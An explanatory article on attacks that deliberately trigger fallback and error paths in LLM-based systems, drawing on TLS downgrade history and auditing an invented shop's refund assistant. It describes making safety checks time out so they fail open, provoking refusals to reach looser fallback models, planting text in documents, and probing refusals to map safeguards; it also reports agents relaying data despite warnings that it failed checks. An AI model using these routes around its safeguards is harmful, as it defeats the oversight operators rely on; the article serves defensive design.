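# Attacks that deliberately trigger an AI system's fallback and error paths, and how to guard against them

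## What fallback paths are and why attackers aim for them

A fallback path is what a system does when its normal way of handling a request fails or when part of the system declines the request. Systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have many fallback paths. If a model does not answer in time, the software may send the request to another model. If a safety filter is down, the software may deliver the reply unfiltered or withhold it. If the software cannot resolve a case, it may pass the case to a person. Engineers write these paths to keep a service running during ordinary failures, and the paths usually work.

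Fallback paths become a security risk when someone can make a component fail at a chosen moment. That person then controls which behaviour runs next, and the fallback may have weaker protections than the normal behaviour.

Engineers knew about this weakness long before language models. MITRE's *CWE-636*, a 2008 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers designs that respond to an error by falling back to a state "less secure than other options that are available". One of its examples is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. The switch keeps a table of where each machine is connected, and when that table overflows, some switches send every message to every machine. An attacker can therefore eavesdrop by flooding the table with false entries. The catalogue's remedy is to cap the number of entries for each connection so that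 the rest of the switch keeps working normally.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant built on a language model, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The message first reaches a gateway, a layer of software between the shop's application and the companies that supply its models. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes businesses using gateways to spread traffic across suppliers, enforce usage limits and control cost. Many gateways include a router, a component that reads each request and chooses which model will answer it. The router might send a question about opening hours to a cheap model and a disputed refund to a stronger one. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on usage data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, reports that over 70% of organisations used three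 or more models.

A safety check reads the message before the model receives it. A safety check is a classifier, rule or second model that inspects a request, a reply or an action and can block it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters on Azure OpenAI, describes checks on both the customer's text and the model's reply.

The assistant then retrieves the information the model needs, such as the order record, the shop's refund policy and perhaps the courier's web page. It adds the text of these documents to the model's input, alongside the customer's words.

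The model can answer in prose or write a structured message that asks for a tool, here the function that issues refunds. (A model that uses tools to work through a task is called an agent.) Permission rules limit what the tool may do. The shop might allow refunds of up to £50 automatically and require approval from a clerk, the system's human reviewer, for anything larger. Fixed rules like these are fast and predictable but ignore context. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them alongside two heavier kinds of check on an agent's actions: trained classifiers that score text against known types of harm, and language models that read the whole exchange and write an analysis before allowing or blocking the action.

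When nothing fails, the tool refunds £30, the reply passes the last safety check, and the customer reads a confirmation a few seconds later.

### Where the request can leave the normal path

Every handover in that sequence can fail. The simplest failure is a timeout, when one component stops waiting for another. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, reviewed 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving systems between April and June 2025. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts, so these timeouts made up roughly a quarter of all the incidents. In one case, the front end reported a timeout on long requests that the machines behind it went on to complete successfully.

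A message can also arrive in a form that the next component cannot read. Ranganathan and colleagues describe speech models that occasionally produced malformed output under heavy load, causing errors in later steps. Pandey and Singh document a case in which the model wrote two tool requests correctly, but a gateway bug merged them into one garbled message.

A refusal happens when a model or its safety check declines to answer, whether or not the software reports this as an error. A fallback model receives a request after the first model has declined it or failed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its most capable public models, explains that many blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model, but attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. Anthropic's interface returns a refusal as a successful response with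 a field that gives the reason for stopping, so software that checks only for error codes will miss it.

Suppliers also set rate limits, which cap how much each customer may use in a given period, and reject calls beyond the cap. Datadog found that 5% of model calls in its data returned an error in February 2026, and that exceeded rate limits caused 60% of those errors. In March the error rate was 2%, and rate limits caused almost a third of the errors, which was still nearly 8.4 million rejected calls.

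The fallback itself often causes overload. Pandey and Singh ran 100 test agents in parallel when their supplier returned a momentary error. All 100 waited the same fixed interval before retrying, so they repeatedly hit the rate limit together, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Randomly varying the waiting times prevents this. The episode is also a small example of a common cause, a single event that produces several faults that would otherwise look independent.

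Sometimes a system keeps running in a degraded mode, with some function or protection missing. Pandey and Singh separate "loud" failures, which set off alarms, from "silent" ones, which return a success code and pass every standard health check while the content is wrong. They consider silent failures more dangerous because nobody investigates a fault that sets off no alarm. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it cannot show how common such failures are. But their reasoning also applies to attackers, who would much rather cause a fault that nobody notices.

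### Failing open and failing closed

When a safety check returns no verdict, the software still has to handle the request. It can fail open, which means letting the request through, or fail closed, which means stopping it.

Door locks involve the same choice. An electromagnetic lock on an emergency exit holds only while current flows, so the door fails open in a power cut. A bank vault fails closed because its bolts stay shut without power. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) buildings bulletin, calls for the locked default on doors to high-value or hazardous areas, and on most other doors except where people need to get in quickly in an emergency. The terms are used inconsistently. The bulletin calls the unlocked door "fail safe", whereas MITRE uses "failing safe" for the opposite of failing open.

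Microsoft's filter fails open. According to Microsoft, a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or cannot finish in time. The response carries an ordinary success code, but there is an error note where the filter's results would normally be. Microsoft advises developers to check for that note. If an application finds it and withholds the unfiltered reply, the system as a whole fails closed even though the filter fails open.

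### What an attacker can gain

The most obvious gain for an attacker is a weaker check. If a safety check fails open, an attacker can get a request through by making the check time out. If a fallback model has looser safeguards than the first model, an attacker can provoke a refusal from the first to reach the fallback. This resembles a downgrade attack, familiar from encrypted web connections, in which an attacker makes two parties, or one system, use a weaker option than the best one available. How much the attacker gains depends on what the fallback can do and how well it is protected. Anthropic sends blocked requests to a model with less dangerous capabilities and its own safety systems, which may block them again.

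Failing closed removes that gain, but it lets an attacker deny the service to others. Zhou and colleagues showed that a single planted document could tie up a safety check shared by several agents and leave the other agents waiting. They found that capping the check's running time does not solve this, because the system must still fail open or closed when the check reaches the cap. Giving customers separate capacity limits the damage. In the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, Microsoft's engineers throttled individual clients and gave high-priority customers isolated endpoints, so one customer's load did less harm to another's service.

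An attacker may also want information. A refusal, an error message or an odd delay can reveal which component stopped a request and roughly why. Anthropic's refusals name the policy area that triggered the block, such as "cyber". Developers need this to fix their applications, but attackers can also use it to map the safeguards' limits. One of Anthropic's countermeasures is to charge for certain refusals even when the model has produced no output, which it says is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge hardly matters to someone who trips a filter once, but it adds up over thousands of probes.

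### Forcing a fallback and blocking one

All of these attacks cause a fallback. An attacker can also prevent one that the system needs, and this can be worse.

Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, compares forged and suppressed fallback orders in future mobile networks, where phones and base stations would run AI models for jobs such as compressing reports about the radio channel. When a model starts to perform badly, the network can order a return to an earlier model or to a conventional method without AI. A forged order to use the conventional method is mainly what Kumar calls a "denial-of-benefit attack", in which the network loses the advantage of the model and little else. If an attacker suppresses a genuine order, the faulty model keeps running. Cryptographic protection against forgery does not help with this because it cannot ensure that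 a message arrives.

An attacker may be able to defeat a fallback just by delaying it. Kumar simulated 150 AI controllers of varying quality, each taking over just as conditions changed, and delayed only the commands meant to correct them. Without correction, the average shortfall in service was 47.0 on the simulation's scale. A rule that returned control to the trusted older controller when performance dropped cut the shortfall to 20.5 if it acted at once, but only to 46.3 if it was delayed by five control steps. A gentler method, which blended the two controllers, had a shortfall of 7.6 without delay and 35.0 with the same delay. The simulation had no attacker, and its steps do not correspond to any fixed time in a real network, so the figures show only how quickly a correction can lose its value.

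Kumar also points to a subtler attack, in which falsified measurements can lead the network to issue an authentic but wrong command. The proposed defence is to protect the measurements as well as the commands, reject replays of old commands, and give each device a fallback it can enter by itself when coordination fails.

In Kumar's case, forcing a fallback does little harm because the system falls back to a sound conventional method. Where the fallback is an unfiltered reply, forcing it is the serious attack. In the shop example, an attacker might force a fallback by getting routine refunds sent to the clerk, which wastes the clerk's time, or block one by keeping a suspicious refund from reaching the clerk, which loses the shop money.

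### Who causes the fault

The attacker may be the user, who controls the input directly, or a third party, since third parties write much of what a model reads. Microsoft uses the term "indirect attacks" for malicious instructions that outsiders place in documents the system will process. Causing a fault can be even easier, because the model does not have to obey the text. Anthropic's checks cover files, web search results, memory and material from connected services, and the company warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block. In the refund example, the wording of the courier's web page could stop the request even though the customer did nothing wrong. Recording which piece of text triggered the block helps staff avoid blaming the customer.

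Most faults have no attacker behind them. Datadog attributes its rate-limit errors to suppliers' limited capacity, made worse by bursts of traffic and retries. Ranganathan and colleagues sorted all 156 of their incidents into operational causes such as bad machines, wrong settings, exhausted resources and faulty rollouts. They had no category for attacks and would probably have recorded a deliberate overload as resource exhaustion, so their study doesn't rule out attacks. It does show how many accidental failures a large service has in three months, and faults caused by an attacker would be mixed in with them.

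Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 earlier studies in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* and observed that accidents and attacks have different origins but often overlapping consequences. A gateway that has a fraction of a second to choose a fallback usually cannot distinguish an accident from an attack, so the fallback has to be acceptable in either case.

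## Lessons from downgrade attacks on encrypted connections

The best-documented attacks on a fallback path target web browsers. Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which replaced the 1996 protocol SSL 3.0 and has had four versions, from TLS 1.0 in 1999 to TLS 1.3 in 2018. For years, browsers retried failed connections with an older version, so anyone who could make a connection fail could make the browser use the older one.

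### Why browsers retried

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a version and on encryption keys. In versions before TLS 1.3, the browser announces the highest version it supports, and the server answers with the highest version that both support. An attacker on the network, such as someone running a public Wi-Fi hotspot, could try to alter the announcement so that the browser appears to support only an old version. To guard against this, each side ends the handshake by sending a code computed from the new keys and the handshake messages it has seen. If the two sides saw different messages, the codes do not match and the connection ends.

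Some servers, however, had faulty software that dropped the connection when it did not recognise the version a browser announced, instead of answering with an older one. Browser makers could not repair other people's servers, so they added a workaround that Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, call the "downgrade dance". The browser tried its newest version first and, if the handshake failed, retried with older versions, down to SSL 3.0 if necessary.

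This workaround bypassed the guard. Each retry was a new connection with a new record, in which the browser gave a lower version as its highest. The attacker only had to block the earlier attempts and did not need to forge anything. Once the browser got down to SSL 3.0, both sides had recorded the same messages, so the codes matched. The browser could not distinguish an attacker from a faulty server or poor reception.

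### POODLE, FREAK and Logjam

Möller and colleagues at Google described POODLE, an attack that reveals secret data sent over an SSL 3.0 connection. SSL 3.0 can encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, filling the last block with padding, but its check for tampering does not cover the padding. An attacker who can intercept the connection and make the victim's browser send many requests can alter each one and watch whether the server accepts it. On average, the server accepts one in 256, and each acceptance reveals one byte of secret data. The target is typically the login cookie, which a browser sends to show that its user has logged in. Anyone who holds the cookie can act as that user.

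Disabling SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server stops the attack. No smaller fix was available, because the other encryption method in SSL 3.0 also leaked information with repeated use. Google's public announcement, *This POODLE bites* (2014), reported that nearly all browsers still supported the protocol, which was then almost 18 years old. Most connections would never have used it without an attacker. A fallback path that almost never runs can still make a system insecure if an attacker can trigger it.

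*Protecting TLS from Legacy Crypto* (Bhargavan) lists two attacks from 2015, FREAK and Logjam, among the failures of old cryptography. Both exploited "export-grade" encryption, a deliberately weak kind left over from US export restrictions. It had been obsolete since 2000, but about a quarter of web servers still supported it, according to *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016). In FREAK, disclosed in March, browsers accepted export-grade keys that they had not asked for. In Logjam, disclosed in May, an attacker tricked a server into a weak key exchange, broke the resulting keys and used them to forge the codes that should have exposed the trick. Logjam showed that the design was circular, because the final check on the negotiation relied on keys that the negotiation had produced, and an attacker who forced a weak enough choice could defeat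 the check.

### The repairs

For organisations that still needed SSL 3.0 for old equipment, Möller and colleagues recommended a retry signal, which became the internet standard RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015). When a browser retries with a lower version, it adds a marker to its opening message showing that this is a retry. If the server supports a higher version than the one offered, it refuses the connection. An old server ignores the marker and connects as before. The codes at the end of the handshake cover the marker, so an attacker cannot delete it undetected unless those codes are weak.

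The signal works only when both sides have updated their software. It can also make connections fail on a large website that runs old and new servers side by side. A browser that retries because of a faulty old server may then reach a new one, which refuses the retry. Moeller and Langley proposed updating all the software with the new TLS version switched off, and switching it on only after the last faulty server was gone. They also said that a browser that remembers which version a server seemed to support must forget it after a refusal. Otherwise, one forced failure could weaken later connections too.

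TLS 1.3 removed the original reason for the retries. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018; revised July 2026) specifies that the browser's opening message carries the version number of TLS 1.2 and lists newer versions in a separate field that older servers can ignore. The standard advises against retrying with older versions because attackers can exploit the practice.

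TLS 1.3 also adds a downgrade marker. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to an older version, it writes a fixed value into part of the random number it sends during the handshake. When a browser that supports TLS 1.3 finds this value, it ends the connection, because both sides could have used TLS 1.3. In the older versions the server normally signs its random number, so an attacker cannot remove the marker unnoticed. One old key exchange method lacks this signature, so the marker gives no protection there.

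The third change extends what the server signs. In TLS 1.2, the server's signature did not cover the choice of encryption method, a gap that Logjam exploited. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the record of the whole handshake with its long-term key, so the protection no longer depends only on keys that the negotiation has just produced.

Removing the old versions took much longer. In January 2016, more than a year after POODLE, Bhargavan and colleagues reported that 10% of web servers still supported SSL 2, the predecessor of SSL 3.0. Rescorla's 2026 edition forbids both SSL versions as well as TLS 1.0 and 1.1. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 and Moeller and Langley's retry signal in the same document.

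### A definition of downgrade resilience

Bhargavan and colleagues defined what these repairs should achieve. The versions and methods that two honest parties each accept and prefer determine what they would choose if nobody interfered. Under their definition, a protocol is downgrade secure if two parties who complete a connection always end up with that choice, even when an attacker controls the network between them.

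An abandoned connection is not a downgrade under this definition. An attacker who blocks every attempt denies service but does not obtain a weaker connection, so a protocol can meet the definition by failing closed.

The researchers also proved that in a downgrade-secure protocol, weak options do no harm if the two parties would never choose them on their own. This holds only while the mechanism protecting the choice is strong. If both parties accept an entirely broken option, no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from forcing them to use it. Often, though, one party can protect the other by refusing the weak option.

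The team applied the definition to real protocols. SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, met it if clients authenticated with cryptographic keys, because both sides sign every message that affects the choice. TLS up to version 1.2 and IKE, which sets up keys for many private networks, did not meet it in general. If version 2 of IKE failed, the software tried version 1, just as browsers had fallen back to older versions of TLS. IKE's specification included a warning about this danger and an instruction to log the downgrade. A draft of TLS 1.3 also had gaps. The server signed the handshake, but an attacker could still push the parties onto an older version without that protection. The team worked with the standard's designers on further defences, which went into the next draft.

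### The same mistake outside encryption

Security engineers had a general rule against this kind of design long before POODLE. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called it "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should deny access unless a rule explicitly allows it. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out legitimate users, who complain until someone fixes it, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let people in, and nobody may notice.

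Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, found a version of this problem in network intrusion detectors, which watch a copy of the traffic and raise an alarm when they recognise an attack. If an attacker floods the detector with more work than it can handle, it falls behind while the traffic keeps flowing, so the system fails open. An AI safety check that reads copies of conversations after delivery has the same weakness. Holding each message until it passes the check fixes this, but a flood can then delay everyone's requests unless the system limits how much work each user can create.

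Error handling has recently gained more attention in web security. *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* (Underhill, 2025) reports two new categories in the draft of a widely used list of web application risks. One of them, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", covers software that does not prevent an unusual situation, does not notice it or responds badly to it (Secure Code Warrior, *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten*, 2025). MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses under this heading, including failing open, detecting an error without acting on it, revealing sensitive information in an error message, and division by zero. The category is evidence that careless error handling matters, but it tells us little about how often attackers cause errors on purpose.

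### Four rules and how they apply to AI

The history of TLS suggests removing weak options, setting a minimum level of security, making downgrades visible, and not letting anyone who benefits from a downgrade influence which option is used.

Removing weak options is the easiest lesson to apply to AI systems. If an application has no code path that delivers an unfiltered reply, no fault in the filter can produce one. The online shop with the refund assistant can remove weak options more easily than the browser makers could, because it controls its own application and usually its gateway settings. However, removing options can make the service less reliable. If the shop removes its only backup model, an outage at its main supplier stops the assistant.

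FREAK shows that software may still accept an option it no longer offers. Rescorla's checklist for programmers includes confirming that attempts to use obsolete features fail. The shop could likewise send a test request for a retired model through every gateway and confirm that each request fails.

When a service needs a backup, a minimum security standard limits how weak that backup can be. The IETF's *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (2026) raises that minimum for future protocols. For an AI system, the minimum would be a list of protections that every path must keep, such as the permission rules and a working safety check. If no available path meets the minimum, the system stops.

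The floor can differ between tasks. Moeller and Langley let browsers leave out the retry signal when the next version down was still acceptable, since a connection using a slightly older version might be better than none. In the shop, a question about opening hours could have a lower floor than a refund.

A fallback should also disable only the part that failed. TLS 1.3 has an optional feature that lets a browser send data in its first message. If this fails because the server appears too old, the browser may retry without the feature, but it should keep TLS 1.3 on. By the same logic, if the shop's refund tool returns a garbled message, the software can drop the tool for that request and keep the safety checks running.

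A downgrade warning is most useful when it reaches a component that can still refuse. The retry signal reached the server before the connection was complete, whereas an administrator could only read IKE's log entry afterwards. The shop's gateway could label each request that has taken a fallback path with the reason, and the refund tool could apply a lower limit to labelled requests. Microsoft's error note on unfiltered replies is one such signal.

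The label has to survive further retries. TLS 1.3 has its own retry for when the browser guesses wrong about which type of key the server will accept. The record of the first attempt carries over into the second, and a second request to retry ends the connection. The old browser workaround carried over no record and had no such limit on retries, so the server could not detect that anything had gone wrong.

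However, a label does not prove that an attack is happening. Moeller and Langley point out that ordinary network glitches can trigger the same refusal, and they tell browsers that retry after a glitch to return to their highest protocol version. The response to a label should therefore not harm an honest customer.

The fourth rule is to protect the choice of model from anyone who would benefit from a bad choice. Much of this is ordinary security work, such as using signatures and access controls to protect the gateway's settings, the fallback label and the messages between components. Customers should not be able to remove the label or choose a model through a hidden field in the request. A less obvious precaution, drawn from Logjam, is that the check on a fallback should not depend on the fallback itself. The shop should not ask its weaker backup model whether switching to that model was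 appropriate.

Rescorla extends the principle to any optional feature, advising designers to stop attackers from forcing or blocking its use, "regardless of whether the feature is believed to cause a security problem". That advice applies to attackers who block a fallback as well as those who force one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

TLS protects a choice made by two honest parties from an outsider who interferes with their messages. A router in an AI system often chooses a model by reading the request, which the attacker may have written. In that case there is no tampering to detect, and a signed record would only confirm that the router received what the attacker wrote.

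The definition from Bhargavan and colleagues does not help much here either. It compares the result with what would have happened without an attacker, but when the attacker wrote the request, there would have been no request without them. If the attacker has only planted text in a document, such as the courier's web page, the result can sensibly be compared with that of the same request without the planted text. The router cannot make that comparison because it cannot identify the planted text, but it can avoid part of the problem by choosing a model before the assistant retrieves any documents.

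For the rest, the practical defence is to make the router's choice matter less. If every model the router can choose meets the floor, an attacker who steers the choice gains little. The shop can also base important decisions on facts the customer does not write, such as the price in the order record, and apply the same refund limit whichever model requests the refund.

The other difference is that TLS versions have a clear order. A server can compare two version numbers and refuse the lower one, which is nearly always right for security. AI models can't be ranked this way, because a less capable model can be the safer one. Anthropic relies on this when it sends many blocked requests to a less capable model. If a gateway copied the retry signal literally and refused every fallback while a stronger model was available, it would return the request to the model whose safeguards had just blocked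 it instead of sending it to the safer one.

A less capable model can also be unsafe, because it may be easier to mislead and may have access to the same tools as the model it replaces. A weaker model that can only explain the refund policy is a reasonable fallback for the customer with the cracked kettle. If it can also issue refunds, the shop needs evidence that it resists manipulation at least as well as the original model.

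## Finding every fallback path in a system

Engineers can secure only the fallback paths they know about. Some of these paths are in settings files, suppliers' documentation or code that another company wrote, so nobody sees them all in one place. Engineers can find them by following a single request through the system and asking at each stage what happens if that stage fails.

The method comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers in fields such as aerospace use to work out how each part of a machine can fail and what happens as a result. The version in NASA's software engineering handbook starts with the smallest components and traces the effects of each failure, first on the surrounding part of the system and then on the whole system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends the analysis to AI failures such as poisoned memory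 and unsupported claims.

An ordinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives less weight to faults that rarely happen, but an attacker can cause a rare fault on demand, as in the POODLE attack. The list of fallback paths therefore has to record who can cause each fault, however rarely it happens by accident.

### Tracing a request

List the components that handle a request in order, including the ones that run only sometimes. Then ask what happens if each component:

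- takes too long to answer
- returns an error
- returns something the next component cannot read
- refuses the request
- reaches a limit on usage, length or cost
- returns only part of the result

For every answer, the reviewer should write down what the system does next in enough detail for someone else to check it, such as "the gateway sends the request to the backup model". If nobody knows, someone has to read the code or cause the fault on a test system.

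*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a design for systems of AI agents in which components would have to supply some of this information. Every interface would declare the kinds of failure it can produce, and each failure record would state whether a retry is safe and whether a person must review the case. The next component cannot determine from a bare "error" whether to retry. Retrying makes sense after a dropped connection but is risky after a payment.

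The next step is to record which protections still apply on that path. A safety check counts only if it runs before the action it should prevent. The step after that is to record who can cause the fault. It might be the customer, the author of a document the system reads, or another customer who overloads a shared component. For some faults, it can only be the supplier or the company's own staff.

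The last entry is whether anyone would notice the fallback, which a log line does not guarantee. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 failures that went unnoticed for a time in a personal assistant that Wu runs. In one, a component could not find a file it needed and ran in an unfiltered mode for five days, and nobody read the log entry that recorded the change. About 70% of the failures came to light because a person read the assistant's output and thought something looked wrong. Wu studied only failures that the automatic tests had missed, so the figure is weak evidence of how well such tests work in general.

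The model's own behaviour belongs on the list too, although no code describes it. When a tool fails, the model may answer from what it learned in training. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes agents that did this after tools denied them access. Their answers were fairly good on general knowledge and very poor on tasks that needed a tool's specialised data, a category that would include a shop's order records.

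Warning a model about a bad result does not reliably stop it from using that result. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents queried online services that sometimes returned wrong counts without an error. Even when agents received a plain warning that a count had failed a consistency check, they reported it in 64.4% of runs. The outcome depended far less on the model when the surrounding software handled failed results.

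### A worked example

The table applies the procedure to the online shop's assistant, which has safety checks on input and output and a £50 limit on automatic refunds. The assistant now also accepts uploaded documents such as receipts. The shop and its settings are invented.

| Stage and fault | Next step | Protections that still apply | Who can cause it | Would anyone notice? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
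| Gateway: customer reaches the message limit | Customer sees a request to wait | All | That customer | Yes, an alarm counts these errors | None needed |
| Document reader: cannot read the file | Model answers from the customer's message alone | Both checks, £50 limit | Customer | No | Tell the customer, and require a readable receipt for a refund |
| Document reader: returns only the first pages | Model treats them as the whole document | Both checks, £50 limit | Customer | No | Mark the text as incomplete and ask for a shorter file |
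| Input check: times out | Message reaches the model unchecked | Output check, £50 limit | Customer, or anyone who overloads the check | Only in a log that nobody reads | Block refunds until the check answers |
| Order lookup: returns an error | Model may guess the order details | Both checks, £50 limit | Mostly accidents | No | Have the software block refunds that lack an order record |
| Model: refuses | Gateway sends the request to a fallback model that can also issue refunds | Both checks, £50 limit | Customer, or the author of an uploaded document | Not from the error count | Count refusals, and remove the refund tool from the fallback model |
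| Output check: returns an unreadable verdict | Software withholds the reply, but any refund has already gone out | All | Mostly accidents | Yes, an alarm counts these errors | Send a standard notice of the refund |
| Clerk: does not answer within a day | Software approves the refund, whatever the amount | Both checks | Anyone who can fill the clerk's queue | Only in a log that nobody reads | Leave the refund pending and alert a manager |
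| Refund tool: answer times out | A software library sends the refund again | £50 limit, applied to each attempt separately | Mostly accidents, or anyone who can overload the tool | Only when the accounts do not balance | Give each refund a unique reference so that the tool pays it once |
| Assistant: cannot resolve a complicated return | A specialist AI agent takes over and opens the uploaded file itself | Output check, £50 limit | Customer | No | Check every refund at the refund tool |

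The output check appears in most rows, but it runs after the refund has gone out, so it can block a harmful reply to the customer but can't stop the refund. When the input check times out, the £50 limit is the only protection left on the refund.

Alarms cover only two of the rows, and the paths in both are fairly harmless. Real systems are likely to have the same gap, because a path that stops a request usually produces an error, while a path that continues with less protection often doesn't.

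### Two paths that a first listing misses

The last two rows are the easiest to leave out. The repeated refund comes from code that the shop did not write, because the libraries that connect an application to a supplier often retry failed calls automatically. According to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*, the Python library for Google's models retries temporary errors up to four times by default. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents automatic retries in one of its libraries too. If the shop's gateway makes three attempts and the library turns each into as many as five calls, one customer message can produce 15 calls. Anyone who can make calls fail can use this to multiply the load on the system, so the shop should allow retries in only one layer.

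Retrying a refund after a timeout risks paying it twice. The first request may have gone through even though no answer arrived in time, as happened with some of Microsoft's long requests. The tool can use the unique reference in the table to detect a repeated request.

Some retries can also continue after a developer switches retries off. Pinecone is a database that AI applications use to retrieve documents. Its documentation page *Retries and Resilience* explains that setting the maximum number of retries to zero affects only the calls that manage the database. Calls that read or write data over the ordinary web interface still get four attempts. One way to find hidden retries is to compare the number of calls the application logs with the number that reach the supplier or the tool.

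The specialist agent's route is easy to miss because no component on it has failed. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, which documents the company's toolkit for building agents, explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that writes the final reply, and tool checks only on the tools they belong to. A diagram with a safety check at each end therefore makes the route look better covered than it is. In the shop, the specialist opens the uploaded file after the handover, so the input check never runs on the file's text.

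OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. For example, a check at the refund tool covers every route to a refund, including any that the listing missed. The check must also finish before the refund starts. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers save time by running an input check alongside the main agent, but the agent may then act before the check finishes.

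Even a careful listing will leave something out. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the assistant's daily audit, as it stood before each one, would not have fully prevented any of them. In 12 cases the audit missed the problem because nobody had thought of that kind of failure. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, and this still finds more than the automatic checks do. The listing also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, and the same changes are a reason to redo the affected rows of the listing.

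### Refusals that look like successes

Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, so refusals do not count towards the error rate that many monitoring systems measure. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to track refusals separately.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 messages a day, of which 50 return errors and 100 end in refusals. If someone then uploads documents that push refusals to 600, the error rate stays at 0.5%. The gateway sends the refused requests to the fallback model, so customers still get answers and have little reason to complain, even though 6% of the shop's traffic now runs on a different model.

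Counting refusals takes care because they come in three forms. When a safety check blocks a request or reply, the field that gives the reason for stopping contains "refusal". A request that fails Anthropic's input validation returns an ordinary error, and a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as normal text. To find these written refusals, the shop has to sample replies or run a classifier over them.

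Other labels can mislead. In a batch of requests, Anthropic lists a refused item as "succeeded". In its Managed Agents service, a refused turn can have the same reason for stopping as a completed one, so the application has to check a second field. Replies cut off by a length limit also need separate handling. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to check the reason for stopping before using any response.

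A retry on another model can hide the refusal further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes three places where a developer can set one up: on Anthropic's servers, in a library or in the application's own code. If the retry happens on the server, the shop's software makes one call and receives one answer. The shop should log which model wrote each reply and whether the request was complete, refused, cut short, paused or failed, and set a separate alarm for each kind of problem.

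### Recording the degraded mode

A system in a degraded mode can look healthy from outside, so Sharma and Shah propose that the software record the mode. Their paper presents a design without test results, but one of Wu's incidents shows why such a record is needed. A weekly review job fell back to a simple text filter when its call to the model failed. The filter produced leftover headings instead of a review, but the job still wrote in its status file that the model had run. The result looked plausible enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

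The record should list which protections ran on each request and which did not. A check that did not run needs a different entry from one that ran and found nothing wrong. Wu's audit counted only checks that reported a failure, so it missed the checks that crashed, and its result showed no problems. An OpenAI library of safety checks has a setting that raises an error when a check fails to run, and handles unsafe content separately.

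The shop can use this record to find every refund it paid while the input check was down, and to exclude those hours from its baseline for normal traffic. If it included them, a long period in degraded mode would make the next one look normal.

A constant fault can also hide other problems. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran 220 trials of a document-auditing AI system whose parts did not yet work together properly. Their monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. A degraded mode therefore needs a time limit, or a named person responsible for ending it.

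### Choosing which paths to fix first

Asking six questions about each of 30 components gives 180 answers, more than most teams can act on at once. A team can rank the fallback paths by how much harm each could cause, how easily an outsider can trigger the fault, and how visible the fault is.

OWASP, a web security group, publishes a rating method that covers all three. It scores each factor from 0 to 9, with higher scores for greater risk. For detection, an attack scores 1 if the application actively detects it, 3 if it appears in a log that someone reviews, 8 if nobody reviews the log, and 9 if it leaves no log. Keeping a log therefore lowers the score by only one point, and reviewing it lowers the score by another five.

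The fallback for a clerk who does not answer within a day rates as critical. An attacker needs some access (7 for opportunity), the attack is easy (5), and the log goes unread (8). OWASP's full method averages eight factors, but these three alone average 6.7, which counts as high likelihood. The possible harm is also high because the refund has no upper limit. If a manager starts reading the log, the average falls to 5 and the rating drops to high. That is worth doing today, but it will not stop a refund issued before the manager reads the log.

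Pandey and Singh go further and argue that visibility almost entirely determines severity. That may hold for ordinary bugs, but it is a poor guide to attacks, because a large payment can be irreversible by the time an alert goes off.

Averages can also hide the worst cases. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so any path that could lead to a catastrophe should go to the top of the list whatever its score. Boston and colleagues similarly used fixed rules to sort findings by severity. They sent 243 to people and left 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking, which cut what people had to read 43-fold. Their system faced no attacker, but one who knew the rules could keep each fault small enough to avoid review, so the automatic tracking should also raise an alarm when minor faults suddenly become more common.

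OWASP recommends fixing the most severe risks first, even when smaller ones are cheaper to fix. Looking for one change that closes several paths also helps. If the refund tool pays only when it has an order record and a completed check of everything the customer supplied, that rule covers the timed-out input check, the failed order lookup and the specialist agent's unchecked file.

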